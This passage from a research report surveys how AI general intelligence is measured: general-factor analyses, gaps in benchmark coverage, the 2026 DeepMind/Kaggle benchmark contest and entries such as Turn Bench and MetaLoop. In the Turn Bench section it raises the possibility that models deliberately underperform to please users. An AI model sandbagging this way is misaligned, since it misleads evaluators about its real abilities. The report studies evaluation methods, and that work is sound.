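The methods and models differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Epoch AI's pool was the most varied, covering vision and computer use as well as text, and its general factor was the weakest.

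A factor can appear only if the pool contains tests of it, preferably several. Nobody could have found a spatial factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, because none of their tests was spatial. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index included almost no computer security benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate score for that domain. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, narrow pools explain why some studies found three factors and others found one. The blog notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence.

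Correlations among models also needn't match those among people. A person who knows a great deal must have been able to learn and remember it, so knowledge is a reasonable sign that their memory for facts works. A language model gets its knowledge in training and may be unable to retain anything a user tells it afterwards. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two abilities may therefore rise together because developers worked to improve both, even if neither depends on the other.

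The most serious problem is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it can't detect one that all people share equally. Suppose five models score 92, 85, 77, 60 and 41 on a knowledge test, and all score zero on a test of remembering last week's conversation. The memory scores don't vary, so their correlation with the knowledge scores is undefined. An analyst would have to drop the memory test, and the general factor would look just as strong as before. The example is realistic, since leading models scored near zero on long-term memory storage when Hendrycks and colleagues tested them in 2025.

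The ECI equation wouldn't reveal the gap either. If every model scored zero on the memory test, the equation could fit those scores only by giving the test a very high difficulty, as if the models needed more general capability to pass it. A saturated test, which every model passes, causes the same problem because its scores don't vary either.

Comparing models only with each other can miss a lot that shows up when people are added to the data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) placed models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both tests.

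The Policy Lab therefore fitted a model with four dimensions, which it called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This model predicted held-out scores much better than a model with a single dimension did. In late August 2026, the best AI models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but probably still below experts on fluid intelligence.

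The evidence for these four dimensions is weaker than the evidence for the general factor. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs settled on one set of dimensions only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy dimension is probably an accident of timing, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results from models newer than mid-2024.

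The evidence supports using a single number to rank language models on familiar kinds of benchmark, and another test of the same kind adds little. But the evidence is against using a single number to judge whether a system has the breadth of human ability. That judgement depends on how well the system does on each dimension compared with people, which correlations among models don't show.

Nobody yet knows why the general factor is so strong. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude component, and somewhat better evidence in the large sums companies spend on specialised training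 data. Both worlds produce similar scores on existing benchmarks, but they would differ on an ability that no developer had trained for. In the deep world, models with a high general score should still do well at it.

Epoch AI suggests running that test with an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark. Choosing one is hard because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to get the most attention, which could make unusual abilities look more separate than they are.

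## Abilities that existing benchmarks leave untested

Benchmark scores can't reveal abilities that no benchmark measures. To find these abilities, researchers have to compare a list of the dimensions of general intelligence with existing tests, then judge whether each test is good enough to support a claim about the ability it is meant to measure.

### What an adequate test requires

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in DeepMind's framework:

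- **Targeted.** Some tasks isolate each faculty, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- **Held out.** The questions ideally stay private.
- **Independently verified.** A third party audits both the tasks and the results.
- **Varied in difficulty for people.** Some tasks are easy for people but hard for AI, and others test the limits of human ability.
- **Varied in structure and format.** Each faculty has several tasks, which might mix multiple choice with open answers, or text with images.

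They also want human scores on the same tasks, since their profiles compare systems with people.

Benchmarks can fail to cover a dimension in several ways. For example, a hypothetical test of social understanding might consist of 200 multiple-choice questions about why characters in short stories act as they do.

| Kind of gap | Example | What a high score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists | Nobody has written questions about negotiation | There is no score |
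| The test is public | The answers are on a website | The system saw them in training |
| The test is saturated | Every leading system scores 97% to 99% | The system is good, but perhaps no better than its rivals |
| There are no human scores | A system scores 80%, but no people have taken the test | The system could be better or worse than most people |
| The test doesn't isolate the ability | The stories are long and full of legal terms | The system reads well and knows some law |

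Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. Collecting missing human scores requires only money and volunteers, while a test that doesn't isolate the ability it is meant to measure may need a complete redesign.

Metacognition can be hard to test separately from other abilities. *AwarenessBench* (2026) checks whether a model that has solved a problem can explain which of the given conditions it relied on. The problems must be hard enough to leave some thinking to explain, but easy enough for weaker models to solve, or the test measures their reasoning instead. *Think²* (2026) criticises researchers for using GLUE and similar language benchmarks to evaluate methods for improving metacognition. These benchmarks mostly require recall and basic comprehension, so a model can do well on them without ever checking its own work.

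### The gaps that DeepMind names

Burnell and colleagues write that useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, and they cite examples of each. They name metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as areas with large gaps. When they announced a public contest for new tests in March 2026, they added executive functions to these four.

The paper asserts four gaps in benchmark coverage in a single sentence, without surveying existing tests or explaining which requirements they fail. Its appendix defines dozens of abilities and cites psychological research on them, but doesn't match them to benchmarks. A reader can't tell whether attention, for example, has no tests, only public ones, or only bad ones. The paper's one general complaint is that many good benchmarks are fully public and so vulnerable to contamination, but this also applies to the well-tested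 areas.

The two lists also leave some faculties unclassified. Burnell and colleagues don't say whether reasoning and generation have adequate tests. They classify world knowledge but not the other four parts of their memory faculty: memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to carry out a plan, and forgetting outdated information. These could easily be as neglected as the abilities they list as lacking adequate tests.

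The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) independently reports that metacognition and creativity remain under-represented among language model benchmarks, although several recent benchmarks test whether models can reason about their own knowledge and uncertainty. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 90 questions on metacognition and also tests learning (98 questions), social cognition (116) and attention (60).

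A test can be too short to close the gap. If a system gets 70% on 60 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the attention test can't distinguish between systems of similar ability.

### What the audits counted

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) looked mainly for a different kind of gap, where a test existed but nobody had run it on most models. They began with a taxonomy of possible uses of a language model, or "scenarios", each combining a task, a subject area and a language. They then chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, calibration and fairness.

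Before Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three. The original papers for two major models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models themselves and raised average coverage to 96.0%, but left 14 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric unmeasured.

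These percentages describe only the scenarios that Liang and colleagues selected, all of them in English. They listed what they had omitted, including other languages and neglected dialects of English, and argued that starting from a taxonomy shows what a benchmark leaves out, which a collection of datasets does not. HELM's coverage of a scenario could also be narrow. Its only dataset for sentiment analysis was made up of English film reviews, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out, so a model could do well on it and still misread an angry letter to a bank.

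Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers assess the quality of 445 benchmarks from papers presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline. Presumably even fewer would meet DeepMind's standard, because it also requires a representative sample of adults.

Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had an uncontested definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

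Bean and colleagues also found that many benchmarks reuse questions written for another purpose. AIME, for example, is a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, and may have missed those that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether abilities such as hearing have adequate tests.

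#### Tests that don't isolate their ability

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same ability agree. They dropped four benchmarks as saturated, because the middle-ranking model scored almost as well as the best one, and another four because of problems with answer formats, which left 48. Akhtar and colleagues found a much larger share of benchmarks saturated, 29 of 60, probably because they compared only the top models. Small, weak models can still get a wide range of scores on a test that the leaders have mastered.

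Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks generally ranked models no more like one another than like knowledge benchmarks. If they isolated reasoning, their rankings should be more similar to one another. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers then predicted models' answers to individual questions using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved the AUROC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two reasoning tests therefore differed slightly more from each other than from knowledge tests.

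A coverage matrix with ticks under both reasoning and knowledge may therefore contain less information than it appears to. The tests don't necessarily measure the same thing, though, because developers may improve reasoning and knowledge together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor from their data.

Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). This supports DeepMind's demand for varied formats, because if every test of an ability is multiple choice, part of the score may reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

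BBQ is a test of social bias, but it can leave bias poorly tested because its scores also depend on reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to decide. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. When companies release a new model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

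#### Benchmarks sorted by ability

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) is the audit closest to DeepMind's claim. It takes the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorts them into three tiers of human abilities. The first tier contains abilities that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language, and the second contains those with partial progress, such as planning and working memory. The third contains those that AI research has rarely explored, including cognitive flexibility, inhibitory control, theory of mind, self-reflection and lifelong learning.

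Each benchmark went into the highest tier that it tested at all. Even under this generous rule, 35 of the 37 benchmarks fell into the second tier. The exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, so at most two benchmarks reached the third tier.

This is useful evidence for four of DeepMind's five gaps, but it has weaknesses. GPT-5.2 assigned the abilities to the benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times to check that the results were stable, but repeating it would not catch a mistake the model makes every time. The result is also partly circular, because the third tier consists of abilities that AI research has rarely explored, and we would expect few popular benchmarks to test those. Finally, launch reports contain only the tests that companies chose, so an ability missing from them might still have a good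 academic benchmark.

Attention is the least well supported of the five gaps. It is in the second tier, along with planning and working memory, and Tolan and colleagues found a lot of research activity on benchmarks for "attention and search". The findings may differ because the lists define attention differently. Burnell and colleagues count finding an object in a picture as perception. Their attention faculty covers abilities such as staying focused over time, ignoring distractions and noticing an unexpected change, so a benchmark that another list counts under attention might not test attention as they define it.

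Two narrower audits found gaps in how benchmarks cover practical work. *AgentAtlas* (2026) examines 15 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine directly score how well an agent uses tools, but only one directly scores memory and none scores efficiency. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that public benchmarks cover 24 of the 41 work activities on a standard American list, and that the other 17 are physical or managerial.

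### Workarounds that hide a gap

A system can also pass a test by using one ability to make up for another it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Their two main examples are using long context windows in place of lasting memory and web search in place of recall.

Suppose an assistant has a context window of a million tokens and reads and writes 50,000 tokens in a working day. It can keep 20 days of work in its context. In a one-hour test, it would look the same as an assistant with lasting memory, but on the 21st day it has to drop or condense something. A test of lasting memory therefore has to involve more text than the context window holds or start a new session. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload a model's attention. They suggest that long-term memory might instead require a component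 that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

Web search hides more than unreliable recall. It also hides a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues consider more serious, which is that a model has no lasting record of its own experience. A search engine can find the date of a treaty, but it can't find what a user said last Tuesday. A tester could separate these abilities by changing the conditions, as in this invented example:

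| Question | Conditions | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which treaty ended a certain war? | Web search on | Searching |
| The same question | Web search off | Recalling facts from training |
| Which guest is allergic to nuts? | Same session, an hour after the user mentioned it | Using the context window |
| The same question | New session, two days later | Storing new information |

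GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on storing new information, although the total AGI Score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. A benchmark that allowed only the third condition would not have shown this lack of progress.

Researchers disagree about how far a test should prevent workarounds. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's components, those components may not be separable, and the results should reflect how people will use the system. But they concede that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. The same model could also appear more intelligent with a better *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

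Giving human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fill the gap, because the history test would then compare how well people and systems search.

Some tests have a workaround for memory built in. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test with the history of the test in the prompt, so they can reread which rules they have tried, whereas people have to remember them. The paper acknowledges that the two versions aren't fully equivalent but argues that the core demands remain. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure cognitive flexibility, but it would be a problem for a human baseline, since some people will make errors only because they forgot an earlier card.

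### Whether an empty column matters

Some empty columns are probably harmless. Mineault and colleagues' third tier includes autonomic regulation, which controls heart rate and similar functions in people, and arousal states such as being awake or drowsy. A language model has no heart rate to control, so a benchmark for this is unnecessary. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one would probably help.

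It is harder to decide whether abilities that compensate for human limits matter for machines. Burnell and colleagues describe attention as critical when a system has limited resources in a complex environment. A machine that can process every word of a document arguably has less need to choose what to focus on. But if long contexts can overload a model, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, machines have limits too and the attention column matters.

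Whether a gap matters also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) argues that a set of benchmarks doesn't need uniform coverage, as long as its coverage is explicit and suits the intended use. A company that wants a system to sort invoices can skip tests of musical judgement, but someone who claims that a system has reached AGI can leave far fewer abilities untested, because the claim is about breadth.

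Another argument is that larger tasks already exercise the missing abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use only one ability. For example, understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Perhaps an agent that can complete a long software project must be able to monitor its own work, in which case a separate test of metacognition would add little.

*AgentAtlas* gives a benchmark one point for an ability that its tasks may require, and two points only if the benchmark scores that ability directly. As with the coffee test, failing a benchmark with one point doesn't show which ability was missing.

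For example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web app with three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. None of the models did this reliably, and the most common fault was an invalid position. In a separate session, the programming agent Claude Code kept using the same failing approach despite repeated feedback, even though its app had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues interpret this as weak metacognition and low flexibility. Weak chess ability could also be part of the cause, and the task can't separate these explanations.

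Success on larger tasks can be ambiguous too. Mineault and colleagues measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, then compared the length that a system completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If a system were equally likely to fail at every moment, the 50% length would be about three times the 80% length (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). It is about five times the 80% length for leading models since GPT-4, and about 25 times for people.

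Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but this ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer errors at each step but haven't become much better at recovering from them. If they are right, models could keep improving on long tasks without getting much better at error recovery, an important part of metacognition.

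The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between models. Mineault and colleagues derived the human figure from two data points, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. A mixture of skilled and unskilled people would also produce a high ratio, even if nobody recovered from errors, because the skilled people would keep succeeding on long tasks. Planting an error in a system's work and checking whether the system finds and fixes it would test error recovery more directly.

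## Building tests for the untested abilities

On 17 March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data-science competitions, opened a public contest to build benchmarks that would fill the gaps DeepMind had named. Each entry competed in one of five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition.

### The contest

Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had until 16 April to build a benchmark on Kaggle's platform and run it on a set of leading models. The organisers promised results on 1 June.

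Kang and Aaron (2026), who work on evaluation at Kaggle, explain in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* why Kaggle wants outsiders to write benchmarks. Kang argues that AI researchers are a tiny group who can't know everything that needs testing. His example, which wasn't a contest entry, is a wastewater engineer in Turkey who knew of fatal accidents in which people hadn't followed safety protocols. The engineer used 20 years of experience to write a benchmark that tests whether AI could help prevent such accidents. A shared platform also helps people who couldn't afford access to five different models.

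This argument is stronger for professional knowledge than for the five abilities in the contest. An engineer knows which mistakes at a treatment plant can kill people, but experimental psychologists are the ones who train to design tests that separate inhibitory control from memory.

The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a website about building software without code. The piece names one grand prize winner, GAUGE by Eros GenAI, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty.

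### A disputed grand prize

Another $25,000 winner drew complaints that summer. A post on Kaggle's forum alleged inconsistencies in the entry, and critics on the discussion site Hacker News called it AI-generated "slop" in a thread that got 385 upvotes and 224 comments within hours. nocode.tech treats the dispute as a case of AI evaluating AI, but gives no evidence of how the judges worked and quotes no reply from Google DeepMind or Kaggle. While the contest was running, Kang had said that judging creativity still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes work too. This was a general remark, so it doesn't show who or what assessed the disputed entry.

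*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tests how models revise their opinions. A model first analyses a problem alone, such as a medical diagnosis. It then reviews its answer using a checklist. Finally, it sees the opinions of eight AI "analysts" and a summary of their consensus, and revises its answer again.

The design is good because it separates the effect of reflection from the effect of social influence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a diagnosis at first, 60% after reviewing its own work, and 85% after seeing the other opinions. A test with only the first and last steps would record a rise of 15 points. The middle step shows that reflection lowered the model's confidence by 10 points and social influence then raised it by 25.

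In a follow-up with 11 models, Abtahi and colleagues inverted the confidence figures in the consensus summary but left the analysts' arguments unchanged. Mistral Small 3.1's score shifted by 11.6 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by only 0.2, which suggests that Mistral relies on the confidence figures and Gemini on the arguments.

The main finding is much weaker. The paper reports that larger models within a family are better at evaluation (judging the quality of reasoning) but not at control (adjusting their strategy and resisting unjustified pressure). These are its own scores for the two families it uses as examples, in the order it lists them:

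| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

In both families, control rises whenever evaluation rises. The paper describes control in the Gemma family as flat, although it rises from 9.8 to 80.1 and then falls.

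The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the checklist's effect. It reports that the checklist increased revision 4 to 15 times across five models, then gives the smallest increase as 1.4 times. It interprets its finding that every model is weakest at evaluation, relative to its other abilities, as a gap between knowing and doing, but a model that knows what to do and fails to do it should be weakest at control.

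People make such mistakes too, so none of this shows that a machine wrote the paper. But if the contest entry contained the same analysis, a judge who compared the main claim with the table should have caught the contradiction.

### Turn Bench

Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which conditions may change partway through, won one of the prizes for executive functions. According to zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the benchmark's two creators wanted games with few possible moves, easy rules and one clearly best strategy, so that a loss would point to a particular weakness. zxsimon compares this to chess puzzles, which test a specific tactic, whereas winning whole games of chess is evidence of general strategic skill.

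In the *farm games*, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm. A farm takes several turns to build but then produces resources without further work. The goal changes partway through the game.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Gathering yields 3 gold a day. A farm takes eight days to build and then yields 8 gold a day. The player needs 90 gold in 20 days. Gathering alone would yield only 60, while the farm would yield 96 in the 12 days after it is built, so the player starts building. After day 4, the goal changes to 12 gold by the end of day 8. The farm can't produce anything by then, but gathering for the remaining four days yields exactly 12, so a player who spends even one more day on the farm will lose.

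Some models reasoned too badly at the start to have any chance of succeeding. Better ones identified the new goal but didn't switch to the right strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. This is strong evidence of a failure of inhibition or flexibility, because the model had already identified its error.

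The *battle games* are a simplified version of Pokémon. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to find out by trial which types are effective against which. Some versions change these relationships during the battle. One model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but then tried its other creatures again, which gave it no new information. It committed to a plan around turn 13, just as the relationships reversed, and then didn't explore alternatives. zxsimon attributes this to both poor working memory and poor flexibility. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the battle games don't isolate a single executive function.

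Each of the two kinds of game has four versions, with 100 scenarios per version, for a total of 800. If the games are independent and a model wins half of them, its win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points across all 800 and about 10 points for a single version. Games of chance need far more rounds. Aaron reports that Kaggle's poker evaluation took about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance.

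Running the games was expensive because models wrote long explanations on each turn and had to reprocess the whole history on the next. To save money, the program ended a game once the model could no longer win. In the farm games, it also awarded a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy after the goal changed. zxsimon found that models that switched correctly almost always went on to win. The shortcut still weakens the test slightly, because the games are also supposed to measure whether a model sticks to a plan, and one that switched correctly but then abandoned the new strategy would get full marks.

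All five people who tried the games found them trivial. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with only 55% of people finding the games trivial (0.55^5 is about 5%). So the result supports the claim that the games are easy for people, but it isn't enough to determine what percentage of people a model outperforms, which a DeepMind profile requires.

zxsimon has two larger doubts. The first is whether the models were trying their best. They might deliberately play badly to entertain or satisfy the user, and other prompts might get better play from them. zxsimon would prefer to test each model with many prompts and report a range.

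The second doubt is whether success in the games carries over to real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test scores to professional performance, but there is little such evidence for language models. zxsimon argues that a good evaluation should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and says Turn Bench does neither.

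### Planning with a known best answer

Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes another entry in the executive functions track, in which the model must assign employees to shifts under a set of constraints. A conventional optimisation program calculates the best possible schedule, so the benchmark can score the model's schedule from 0 to 100 instead of just passing or failing it. New problems can be generated automatically, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact questions before, though developers could still train a model on similar ones.

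The smallest schedules have 105 slots to fill and the largest have 3,360. These are the four highest-scoring models:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average score of the four models but the second-highest score on large schedules. GPT-5.4 has the second-highest average but the lowest score on large schedules. The averages would therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a big hospital.

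Lothian argues that increasing the schedule's size shows where each model's planning fails, but low scores on large schedules may also reflect lapses in attention. A model filling 3,360 slots has to keep track of the same rules over a very long answer, so one that plans well but loses its place would also score badly. A tester could separate the two abilities by giving the model a complete large schedule and asking it to find the broken rules, which takes sustained attention but almost no planning.

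### Using bets to measure metacognition

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number. zxsimon gives two reasons to distrust that number: it might be a meaningless artefact of training, and even if it is accurate, it may not affect what the model does. Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they want, so they often look at what people buy instead. A tester can similarly make the model bet and infer its confidence from the bets.

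Suppose a model wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining to answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, or 4p − 3. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. To maximise its average winnings, the model should therefore answer if it is more than 75% confident and decline if it is less confident.

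The tester can narrow the range by changing the stakes. With a $9 penalty, answering is worth 10p − 9 dollars on average, so the threshold rises to 90%. A model that accepts the first bet and declines the second has an implied confidence between 75% and 90%.

The results also show whether that confidence is justified. If the model answers 200 questions with the $3 penalty and gets 60% right, it wins $120 and loses $240. It would have done better to decline every question, so it is overconfident.

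This calculation assumes that the model is indifferent to risk. A player who minds losing $1 twice as much as they enjoy winning $1 will treat the $3 penalty as $6 and answer only when they are more than 86% confident (6/7). If they are 80% confident, they will decline, and the tester will wrongly infer that their confidence is below 75%. Models also differ in how much risk they take. Aaron reports that Grok often bets everything in Kaggle's poker games, while other models play more cautiously and some newer ones lose because they avoid risk. Testers therefore learn most from a bet when the model also states its confidence, since a gap between the two shows that the model isn't acting on its stated confidence.

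*MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, provides one of the strongest tests of metacognition because it also includes results from 460 people. Its seven tasks cover a cycle of recognising uncertainty, acting on it (for example, by declining to answer, changing strategy or correcting an error) and learning from feedback. Most of the 12 leading models tested gave useful signals of confidence but failed to act on them appropriately. Only one model combined good calibration with rational betting.

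People also had trouble acting on their uncertainty. They were too averse to losses, while models were overconfident. People were clearly better than models only at detecting when a question needed clarification.

Accuracy didn't predict metacognitive ability in these tests, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) suggests this may be because models are good at recognising hard questions but bad at recognising wrong answers. It asks models for a confidence score before they try a problem and after each attempt. These scores help decide which problems need more computation, but are much less useful for telling which of several attempts at the same problem is right.

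A betting test could miss this weakness. If its questions vary a lot in difficulty, a model can do well by betting on the easy ones without checking its own work. To test error detection, a tester could show the model two of its own attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong, and ask which it would bet on. The model then couldn't use the problem's difficulty to choose between them.

Other new metacognition tests are harder to interpret. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the contest's metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items. The best model scored 0.58, but there are no human scores for comparison. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, divides calibration into five parts but warns in the subtitle that the result is "not a validated metacognition scale".

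### Learning, attention and social cognition

Turn Bench's battle games require some learning, since the player has to find out which creatures are effective. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes as easy for people but still hard for AI, also require some learning. But winning either kind of game depends on other abilities too.

Looking at how a score changes over time isolates learning better than looking at the total. Imagine that two systems each play 80 rounds of an unfamiliar game and win 48:

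| System | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–40 | Rounds 41–60 | Rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 wins | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| B | 12 wins | 12 | 12 | 12 |

System A has learned a lot, while B shows no sign of learning and may have started with a better guess. Testing whether A retains what it learned would require a new session, where it might begin at 6 wins or at 16.

The same approach works for attention. A tester could give a system 100 arithmetic problems, then equivalent problems with irrelevant sentences added. If one system drops from 95% to 70% and another from 72% to 70%, both have the same score on the harder version, but the first is easily distracted, while the second is just worse at arithmetic. This would cover only one part of attention as DeepMind defines it. Another part is noticing unexpected changes, which Turn Bench may partly test in a "silent" version of the farm game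 that presumably doesn't announce the new goal. A model that fails there might have missed the change, or noticed it and failed to adapt, so testers have to read its explanations to find out which.

For social cognition, ReLearn (2026) ran a challenge with two tracks. In the first, a system watches a video, reads a description of the scene and infers what a single character is trying to do. In the second, it watches several characters interact, reads their dialogue and infers their beliefs, their social goals (such as whether one wants to help another) and what each thinks the others' goals are.

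This is closer to ordinary social life than a written puzzle about a hidden marble is, because the system must pick out the relevant facts itself. But it mixes social understanding with vision. A system that mistakes a cupboard for a fridge may get a character's goal wrong even if it understands people well. Adding a version with a complete written description and no video would help separate these two causes of error. The challenge tests only whether a system can interpret other people's behaviour, so a high score wouldn't show that it could negotiate or cooperate.

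### What the new tests still lack

The new tests come closer than most older benchmarks to isolating the abilities they are named after, but each leaves other explanations for a low score:

| Test | Ability | People tested | Another possible cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Bench | Executive functions | 5 | Poor reasoning at the start of the game |
| Lothian's schedules | Planning | None reported | Losing track of a long answer |
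| *MetaLoop* | Metacognition | 460 | An unusual attitude to risk, in the betting task |
| *MEDLEY-BENCH* | Metacognition | None reported | A judge that prefers a different style of explanation |

The last entry is a risk because *MEDLEY-BENCH* relies partly on judges' assessments, and 100 of its 130 problems deliberately have no single right answer. Its raw scores for the four metacognitive abilities also correlate at 0.79 to 0.94, so they barely distinguish one ability from another.

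Only *MetaLoop* has enough human participants for a useful comparison, and even its 460 people may not be the representative sample that DeepMind wants. A human baseline for Lothian's largest schedules would be hard to collect, because few volunteers would fill in 3,360 slots by hand. Scheduling software would make the task easier, but it would no longer test their planning.

Secrecy is the hardest requirement to meet in a public contest, since Kang describes open-source results as part of the purpose of Kaggle's contests. Anyone can play Turn Bench's games online, and Petrova and colleagues are releasing their benchmark with the scoring code, the models' answers and the human data. Openness lets outsiders find mistakes, as the dispute over the grand prize showed, but it also lets developers train on the test. One compromise would be to publish the rules and scoring code but withhold a set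 of newly generated games or schedules for the official scores.

Outsiders also need to know exactly which system a tester ran. Kang recalls that a company objected to its results on a Kaggle benchmark, reran the test and published much better ones. The company had turned on compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long session, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. In a battle game with 20 turns of history, a setting like this could determine whether the model remembers on turn 13 what it discovered on turn 3.

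## Turning results into a profile or a single score

To tell whether a system that scores 62% on an attention test is good or bad at paying attention, testers need a human standard to compare it with. If they use several tests, they also need a rule for combining the results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a different standard and a different rule from Burnell and colleagues, so the same system could look very different in their two reports.

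### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, because real-world tasks often require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education. Testers calculate one score per faculty for each person and the system, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

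Suppose 500 people take a set of attention tests and the system outperforms 310 of them. That puts it at the 62nd percentile, with a margin of error of about 4 points from sampling people alone. Even if a system outperformed all 100 people in a sample, 3% of the population could still be better than it. To support a claim that it is at the 99th percentile or above, it would have to outperform everyone in a sample of about 300.

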